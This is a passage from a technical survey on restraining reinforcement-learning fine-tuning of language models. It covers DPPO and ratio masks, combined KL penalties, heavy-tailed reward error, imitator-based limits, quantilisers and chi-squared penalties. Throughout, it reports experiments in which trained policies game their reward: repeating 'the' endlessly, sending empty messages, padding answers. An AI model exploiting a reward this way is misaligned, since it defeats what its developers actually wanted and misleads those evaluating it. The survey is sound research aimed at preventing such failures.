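The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With δ = 0.15, DPPO allows the change from 0.0001 to 0.01 and blocks further movement after the change from 0.99 to 0.80. PPO does the opposite. But most of the paper's large experiments with this estimate used δ = 0.2, which would allow both changes.

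The estimate also ignores movement among the other tokens. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.3 while another's falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the estimate is zero but the true total variation is at least 0.5. A fuller version tracks the 20 most likely tokens, which held at least 99% of the probability in a run the team checked. Both versions performed about equally well.

Allowing larger relative changes to the probabilities of rare tokens also speeds up learning. The tokens that PPO blocked most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often mark a turn in the reasoning. When the team removed clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned considerably faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but the policy's outputs then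 lost variety and its reward fell.

In five larger experiments on competition mathematics, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO with PPO-style clipping. GRPO collapsed in one of the five, and a method with no step limit collapsed in another. DPPO's designers ran all of these comparisons.

In the same paper, Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. DPPO's better step limit made training faster and more stable, but the policy still over-optimised the reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO had reached a reward of 51.3, compared with 36.7 for GRPO, and after 450 steps the rewards were 70.3 and 45.2. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test in which a language model judges the answers, later versions of the DPPO-trained model did worse than the one from step 150. Qi and colleagues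 attribute this to reward hacking and report the step-150 result, a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9%.

### Other masks

GLM-5's developers used a mask called IcePop to handle the numerical mismatch. During training on reasoning tasks, IcePop drops a token from the update if π_old/μ is below 1/2 or above 2, whatever the token's advantage. PPO's clipping then applies to the first part of the ratio. The developers removed the reference penalty from this stage and describe the training as entirely on-policy. If that means a single update per batch, the first part of the ratio is always 1, so only IcePop has any effect of the two limits.

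Lambert describes a similar mask in Moonshot AI's Kimi models, which requires the logarithm of the ratio to fall within an interval. He groups both masks with DPPO because all three drop a token's gradient when the policies differ too much. But masks based on ratios keep the weakness DPPO was designed to remove. For example, GLM-5's mask keeps the gradient of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, but drops that of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003.

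DPPO blocks updates only after the policy has passed the limit, as *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains, so a large gradient step can still overshoot. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO still determines an update's direction from the sampled token's ratio alone.

Another difficulty is that DPPO applies the same threshold to every token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a change near the start of a response deserves more caution, because it affects every token that follows. Changes also accumulate, so a response can end up very different even if every token passes the test. The paper's method tightens the threshold as the earlier part of the response drifts.

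*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead proposes discarding a whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds the limit. This could waste a lot of data on long tasks. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, about 63% of 10,000-token responses would be discarded.

A policy can stay close to the sampling policy without learning well. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compared several methods on search tasks with stale data. Two ended with nearly the same KL divergence from the sampling policy, about 0.0033 nats, but one had changed much less and earned a lower reward. The paper's own mask blocked fewer than 1% of tokens for most of training, but this rose to 4.8% by step 800 as the effects of stale data accumulated.

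### Pulling towards two policies at once

He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that PPO's step limit and a reference penalty increasingly conflict when training combines them. Each update has to keep the policy near both its current version and its initial version, and as these move apart, fewer policies are close to both. But the reference term is a penalty, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

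Their alternative combines the two restraints in one penalty. Writing π₀ for the initial policy and π_t for the current one, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[A] - \beta\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big)$$

where A is the advantage and α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the penalty that pulls towards the initial policy. This is equivalent to a single KL penalty against a blend of the two policies, proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α). If the initial policy is cheerful 10% of the time and the current one 50%, the blend is cheerful 25% of the time at α = 0.5 and about 45% at α = 0.1. As the current policy moves, the blend follows it.

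The formula also shows where repeated updates lead. The best policy at each update is proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α) e^(A/β). Setting the new policy equal to the current one gives

$$\pi \propto \pi_0\,e^{A/(\alpha\beta)}$$

With exact updates and a fixed reward scale, training therefore ends at the same policy that an ordinary reference penalty of strength αβ would produce. Lowering α with β fixed weakens the limit on total distance from the reference policy, and setting α to 0 removes it.

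He and colleagues first added the combined penalty to PPO. Win rates against the initial model were 80.9% with standard PPO, 88.4% with the penalty in place of clipping, and 90.4% with both. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the new versions also used a learning rate three times as high and made one pass over each batch instead of four. Their values of αβ were 0.006 and 0.009, well below the 0.03 that standard PPO used as β. The same model judged the answers and supplied the training reward, so the gains could include over-optimisation.

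The team then developed a simpler method, DAR, which trains on the policy's own responses and gives more weight to those with high advantages. With GPT-4-Turbo as a separate judge, DAR won an average of 92.4% of comparisons with the initial model across three tasks, while GRPO won 85.2%. This is stronger evidence of real improvement, but DAR also changes how the policy learns. When the team optimised the same combined objective with ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward collapsed.

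They also report that DAR earns more reward for a given amount of KL. But for DAR they measured the combined divergence with α = 0.1, which mostly weights the distance from the current policy. The other methods had no such term, so the result does not show that DAR stays closer to the initial model for the same reward.

The trade-off is clearest when α varies and β stays at 0.05. Lowering α improved performance but also lengthened responses. At α = 0, which leaves only the pull towards the current policy, the model began to exploit the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses never reached an end-of-text marker.

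## When does a KL penalty fail to protect?

A penalty for diverging from a reference policy can protect only if two conditions hold. First, large gains in proxy reward must require large divergences; otherwise, the policy can make those gains with little penalty. Second, the reference policy must behave acceptably, including in situations its training data did not cover. Two lines of theory examine what happens when one of these conditions fails.

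### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It shows that a KL penalty's protection depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential function, as it does when the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

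Suppose a policy shifts a probability of 0.001 onto responses with a proxy reward above 10,000 and leaves the rest in proportion. Its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10. The cost depends on how likely those responses were under the reference policy. If their total probability rises from p to q, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = q\,\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

With a tail of 1/t³, p is 10⁻¹² and the divergence is about 0.02 nats. With an exponential tail, e⁻ᵗ, the same shift costs about 10 nats. The difference grows further out in the tail:

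| Proxy reward above | New probability | Gain (at least about) | KL with tail 1/t³ | KL with tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In each row, the policy assigns probability 10/t to responses worth more than t, which gives a KL divergence of roughly 10/t times ln(1/p). For the exponential tail, ln(1/p) equals t, so the divergence stays near 10 nats. For the heavy tail, ln(1/p) is 3 ln t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

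Kwa and colleagues prove both cases in general. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the reference policy, then for any average reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that limit. If the tail is light, a limit on KL also limits the gain in average reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. Both results apply to language models, because the reward depends only on the finished response and a model that writes token by token can represent any reweighting of whole responses.

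Raising β does not help when the reward has a heavy tail. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each response by exp(reward/β), but with a heavy tail these weights sum to infinity for every β. No best policy then exists, because another policy can always achieve a higher penalised reward.

### What happens to the true reward

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence cannot improve it much. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward ends up no higher than under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem shows only that the true reward fails to improve. The true reward can fall a lot if very bad outcomes also have a heavy tail, because the same calculation applies to losses. With a tail of 1/t³, shifting a probability of 0.001 onto outcomes with a true reward below −10,000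 would lower the average by at least about 10, again with a divergence of 0.02 nats.

With light tails the outlook is better, provided the error is independent of the true reward. The weight on each response then splits into two factors:

$$e^{(\text{true}+\text{error})/\beta} = e^{\text{true}/\beta}\cdot e^{\text{error}/\beta}$$

The best policy favours high true reward as strongly as if it had been trained on the true reward itself, and it separately favours large errors. The errors use up divergence without reducing quality. As β falls towards zero, the true reward grows without limit, provided it has no upper bound and the sum of the weights stays finite.

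Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and they show that the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of true reward is not enough. In their counterexample, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If we select responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then as the threshold rises, they come almost entirely from the noisy middle range, so their average true reward stops improving. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but the correct value is 1, because within the noisy range a higher true reward still makes it easier to pass the threshold. If the noisy range ran from −3 to −2 instead, the limit would be −2, which is worse than no selection. Light-tailed errors can therefore cause over-optimisation when they depend on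 the true reward.

### The same problem without a penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed error can also cause failure without a KL penalty, when responses are selected for scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true reward has no upper bound, the average true reward instead grows without limit.

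When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a response's true quality has almost no effect on whether it gets a very high score. If the probability of an error larger than t falls as 1/t³ and the threshold is 10,000, two extra points of true reward make a response only 1.0006 times as likely to pass. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, the same two points can make it about 80 million times as likely.

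In a simulation of best-of-n with n up to 65,536, the true reward varied twice as much as the error in ordinary samples. When the errors were normally distributed, the true reward kept rising with n. Six combinations used log-normal or Student-t errors, which have heavy tails. In five, the true reward began to decline at an n of around 100 or 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked near the largest n tested.

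El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the proxy and true rewards correlate among the highest scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. With independent errors, the result depends on both distributions:

| True reward | Error | Among the highest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and the true reward levels off |
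| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform | Power law | The correlation turns negative; the true reward rises, then falls |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

A heavy-tailed error is thus harmless if the true reward has a heavier tail. The negative correlations come from a property of power laws. With a tail of 1/t³, errors above x exceed x by x/2 on average. A response with a true reward of 0 needs an error above 10 to score above 10, and the responses that do so score 15 on average. With a true reward of 1, the error only has to be above 9, and the average score is 14.5, so among responses that score above 10, the ones with the lower true reward score higher on average.

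El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that even mild selection can be counterproductive when the true reward is bounded and the errors follow a power law. Keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates may do harm even if the proxy and true rewards have an overall correlation of 0.99. That threshold does not apply to other distributions. In an example with power laws on both sides, the formula behind it would give a threshold of the top one in 256, but the correlation turned negative only at around the top one in four million.

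With independent power-law errors and a bounded true reward, the true reward eventually falls back to its starting average. Dependent errors can do far more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same average and variance at every level of true reward, but a thicker tail where the true reward is lower. Stricter selection then drives the average true reward towards minus infinity, and nobody could detect this danger from the error's average and variance alone.

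El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that changes its users' tastes. The proxy underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape those tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and true rewards had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy reward had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward among the candidates was 56,539. They present this very simple model as an illustration, since it cannot show how often such failures happen in deployed systems.

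### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that had performed reasonably well on a standard benchmark: a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

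The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were both roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether that tail was heavy in the technical sense. The result on Llama's text is more relevant because a reference policy is a language model and does not choose tokens at random.

Samples reveal little about events much rarer than one in 16,000. The team therefore also searched for sequences that Starling would reward highly, using a method originally developed to find inputs that bypass a model's safety training. The best sequence it found scored 2.2377, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340.

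The paper illustrates how poor an exploit this is with a policy that uses the sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats. The paper gives the gain in reward as 0.02571, but its calculation, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.0190. The printed figure would be right if Llama's average reward were −0.3329, so the paper may have dropped a minus sign. Either way, the gain is so small that a β of 0.002 would cancel it. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give only the best one in about 630,000 of Llama's responses.

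An important limitation of the search is that it selected for high reward but not for high probability. Tokens in its best sequence had an average probability of about 1 in 24,000. A fluent exploit might score lower but require far fewer nats of KL divergence, and nothing in this search would have favoured it.

Kwa and colleagues add that they searched only a small part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed proxy reward also does not prove that the error is light-tailed, since a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could offset each other, though they consider this unlikely. Their results do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause them. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. Other possibilities are that OpenAI's reward models had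 heavier tails, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

Later work has not found clear evidence of heavy tails in this sense. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data, as did the proxy in its own experiments. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses to each, and found a wide range from light to heavy. But it scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and it uses "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum. The result therefore does not contradict the earlier tests, though it suggests checking prompts separately, since a pooled sample could hide unusual ones.

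### Would training find these policies?

The theorems show that bad policies exist within a small KL distance, but training may never reach them. If responses scoring above 10,000 appear once in 10¹² samples, a run with two million samples, like that of Ziegler and colleagues, would almost certainly never produce one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are only one family of high-scoring solutions. They think that, with an ordinary penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too.

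The paper gives a more pessimistic account of a fixed KL budget or a controller that holds KL at a target. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits raise the proxy reward but use up more of the budget, so the policy must either exploit less often or give up some quality. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, giving up quality reduces that reward by less. The argument is informal, and the paper does not prove that training would behave this way.

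Training can reach an extreme exploit if milder versions of it already raise the reward. Kwa and colleagues showed this with a 1-billion-parameter model trained by PPO with an adaptive KL penalty. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, treated as the "true" reward, plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote long strings of "the", and its proxy reward passed one billion.

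Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails differently. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and raised the proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. With the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of responses stays the same, so a test of how often the reward model picks the better response would not detect the change. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its reference, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Because the transformation greatly enlarges the highest scores, the same β may also have restrained the policy less than it would have with the original reward.

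Both experiments confirm that the failure can happen, but in both the researchers deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping extreme rewards would have prevented the failure in their experiment.

Bounding the reward above and below removes the strict form of this failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward cannot differ between the two policies by more than their total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore allows a gain of no more than 0.1. Pass-or-fail verifiable rewards are already bounded this way. The bounds must be reasonably tight, because a cap of 10,000 would allow an average gain of about 10 at 0.02 nats if a heavy tail extended up to the cap.

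Bounding the reward has drawbacks. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where profits really do have heavy tails. With a clipped reward, the agent would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. A bound also doesn't stop ordinary over-optimisation. In the earlier three-response example, the exploit had a proxy reward of only 6 and still dominated the policy once β was small enough.

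### Close to an imitator, far from the person

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that involves the reference policy and can occur even with rewards between 0 and 1. A policy kept close to a pretrained language model may not stay close to what people would do, even though the model imitates human writing.

KL divergence does not work that way, because it does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose that in some situation a trusted person would never delete a shared file, while a model that imitates the person gives deletion a probability of 0.01. The divergence from the person to the imitator is

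$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.01 \text{ nats.}$$

A trained policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes does something the person never does.

Training an imitator keeps only the first of these divergences small. It weights errors by how often people take each action, so it barely penalises giving a small probability to actions they never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions much more common. Suppose a person would take some action once in a billion cases. A policy that always takes it would have a KL penalty of 20.7 nats measured against the person. If the imitator gives the action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty measured against the imitator is only 6.9 nats.

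### Why novel situations weaken the constraint

An imitator has to spread its probability more widely in unfamiliar situations, because its data do not show what the person it imitates would do. Cohen and colleagues analyse this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. It covers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, and assigns a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ to a hypothesis whose program is L bits long.

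For each hypothesis about the person, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts behaviour that maximises the reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so the longer hypothesis keeps its relative weight however much of that data the imitator has seen.

The extra length covers a description of the event, the reward and the level of reward to reach, plus a search procedure. If this came to 20 bits, the imitator would assign the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million when the event occurred. Switching to that behaviour would then add no more than 14 nats to a policy's KL divergence. That limit includes all the policy's later actions, because after the switch it follows one of the imitator's hypotheses. A policy could also behave normally until the event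 and leave its KL budget unused until then.

The theorem is more worrying the shorter that extra program is. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part small, but if the total came to 1,000 bits, the upper bound on the KL divergence would be 693 nats, and the theorem would not show that a KL limit of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. The theorem also doesn't establish whether reward-maximising behaviour is harmful. For that, the paper relies on other work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on incomplete proxies.

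More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof needs only the passage of time, because after a billion steps of data, step ten billion has still never happened, and it takes very few bits to describe. The result is somewhat weaker in practice than it sounds, since the simplest new event may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, and a real imitator may not expect new behaviour just because the number of steps is round. As a practical comparison, the paper uses self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

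Cohen and colleagues still consider KL a better safeguard than total variation. With a total variation limit instead, the only actions to become more likely would be those optimal under the proxy reward, even if the reference policy were perfect. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

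To test part of the argument, the team trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had only been pretrained, played the student and served as the reference policy. A sentiment classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

The team first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning anything useful. They therefore built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats over a whole episode into the policy network. They trained three teachers with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

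The 20-nat teachers learned to send empty messages, and the student's replies were empty too. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5, and empty replies are so short that many fit into one episode. The teachers also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after several empty turns a model trained to predict text assigns high probability to another, so each further one adds almost no divergence. The 10-nat teachers used nearly their whole KL budget on the same strategy, with partial success.

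The team asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues then trained the teachers further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the divergence allowed per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat teachers and rose for the 20-nat ones. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over an episode, since the average per token can look small even after a one-off switch to very different behaviour.

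A 10-nat budget lets a policy pick out one conversation in 22,000. The team doubt that even that share of real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they think the trained policies were further from real people than from Mixtral, though they did not measure this. They also did not test a more faithful reference policy, so they cannot separate the effect of imperfect imitation from that of a large budget. Even with perfect imitation, a 20-nat budget would let a policy pick out one conversation in 485 million.

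The experiment is consistent with the claim that a policy can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour with only a small KL penalty. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned a reward.

Mixtral does not perform Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it is a reason to expect trouble as models reason more carefully. But the theorem gives no estimate of how much probability a real network assigns to behaviour that people never show, which could be more or less than the ideal imitator would assign.

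### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy changes the reference policy instead of the penalty. The new reference policy is an imitator that Cohen and two co-authors had developed earlier. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help.

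For example, suppose that two equally plausible hypotheses remain about what someone would do in a new situation:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Ordinary Bayesian imitator | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Delete the file | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.2 |

The ordinary imitator assigns deletion a 10% probability, which a trained policy could increase. The cautious imitator assigns it zero probability because, under one plausible account of the person, they would never do it.

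If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person. Cohen and colleagues show that the correct hypothesis stays in the set with high probability if the cutoff for plausibility is low enough. But a lower cutoff keeps more hypotheses, which tends to mean more requests for help. These requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, so the chance of asking can exceed 10% only a limited number of times.

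This guarantee applies to an imitator that nobody can build, because computing it is intractable. Cohen and colleagues have not run experiments with it, and they expect staying close to human behaviour to limit how far a system could surpass people. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but where a mistake could be catastrophic, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

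## Do other limits work better than a KL penalty?

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a response becomes, so it stays small when a very rare exploit becomes an occasional one. The most direct alternative is to cap how much more common a response can become.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantiliser, an idea that *Correlated Proxies* credits to Taylor (2016), ranks the responses of a trusted base policy by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from those responses in proportion to their probability under the base policy. With q = 0.01, it gives a typical response from the top 1% rather than the single best one.

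No response can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. For any cost c(y) that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}{q}\,c(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[c]$$

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected damage is at most 100 times the base policy's. If the base policy causes 10,000 units of damage once in ten million responses, its expected damage is 0.001 units per response, and the quantiliser's is at most 0.1. The bound holds however wrong the proxy is, and applying it doesn't require knowing in advance what the damage would be.

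A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base policy. Other policies with the same divergence can be much more dangerous. One could give a response 38% of the time that the base policy gives once in a million times, whereas the quantiliser would give it at most once in 10,000. Heavy tails are also less of a problem for the quantiliser. If the base policy's probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, the top 1% of its responses have an average proxy reward of only about 7.

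Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee. The density of its chosen response, n·uⁿ⁻¹, never exceeds n, so the expected harm from best-of-100 is also at most 100 times the base policy's. This bound does not guarantee that the policy improves, and Gao and colleagues still saw the gold reward of best-of-n peak and then fall.

A quantilizer's safety also depends on the base policy. If an imitator deletes a shared file in 1% of cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make deletion 100 times as likely, so it could delete the file every time. The factor also multiplies over successive decisions. An agent that applies q = 0.01 separately to each of ten decisions could make a sequence of actions 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. Ranking whole sequences avoids this, but finding one in the top 1% then takes about 100 complete attempts.

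### A steeper penalty

The chi-squared divergence charges for rare outcomes more gradually than a hard cap and much more heavily than KL:

$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y \frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)} - 1$$

In the earlier example with a 1/t³ tail, raising the probability of extreme responses from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 produced a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is about 0.001² / 10⁻¹², or one million. If the policy gives probability 10/t to responses worth more than t, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows and exploits become more extreme, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100t.

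A policy can raise its average proxy reward above the reference policy's by at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Limiting this divergence therefore limits the gain for any reward with finite variance, including one with a 1/t³ tail. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the bound no longer limits the gain.

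The penalty also changes the shape of the best policy. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability is multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. Under a chi-squared penalty, the multiplier is a straight line in the reward, cut off at zero. The earlier example, in which A is acceptable, B is better and C is a rare exploit, shows the difference. Each row uses a setting at or near the best one for the true reward:

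| Restraint | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.472 | 0.518 | 0.010 | 1.46 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 1.91 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.4 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.98 |

The KL penalty must be strong to keep C rare, which leaves almost half the probability on A. The other two limits can eliminate A while keeping C rare. But the example favours them, because the reference policy gives B 399 times as often as C. If B and C were equally rare, then under any of these limits the policy would give the exploit, C, at least as often as the good response, B.

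### A guarantee for correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* derives a chi-squared penalty from an assumption about the proxy: that it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. Writing Δ for a policy's gain over the base policy and σ for a reward's standard deviation under the base policy, the paper proves that

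$$\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{true}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

One way to see why is to split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated remainder. With each scaled to a variance of 1, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times the remainder. In the worst case, the policy raises the remainder by √χ², the most its divergence allows. Any proxy gain beyond the remainder's contribution must come from the true reward.

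If the correlation ρ is 0.8, √(1 − ρ²) is 0.6. A policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 1 is guaranteed to gain at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations of true reward. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement.

The condition for a guaranteed gain resembles the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. Both require the proxy gain per unit of distance to exceed the sine of the angle between the two rewards, which is √(1 − ρ²) if ρ is the cosine of that angle. Both also share the weakness that someone has to know how good the proxy is. *Correlated Proxies* turns the bound into a training objective by subtracting σ_proxy√(1 − ρ²) times √χ² from the proxy reward. If no policy makes the result positive, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement over the base policy.

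### Where small changes lead

The divergence in this theorem compares occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit. Comparing only the actions can miss large differences in the states the policies reach.

Suppose a patient's glucose reading moves up or down by one unit after each dose of insulin, and the base policy makes both moves equally likely. A second policy gives slightly less insulin, which makes an upward move 55% likely. The two policies differ by only 0.005 nats per dose. After 2,500 doses, the base policy's readings usually lie within about 100 units of the start, but the second policy's readings average 250 units above it.

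Something similar happened in the paper's glucose simulation, where the proxy overweighted the price of insulin. A policy whose doses stayed close to the base policy's still took the patient far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a lower bound on true reward in general. In this example, though, adding up the KL divergence over all 2,500 doses would give 12.5 nats, so part of the problem is averaging the divergence over steps, as Cohen and colleagues also warned.

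Occupancy measures are harder to compare than actions, because no formula gives the probability of reaching a state. The method therefore trains a second network to tell which policy a state-action pair came from, and uses the network's output to estimate the ratio of the pair's frequencies under the two policies.

The experiments covered the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks of Pan and colleagues, a language model with a larger reward model as the true reward, and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method:

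| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
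| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
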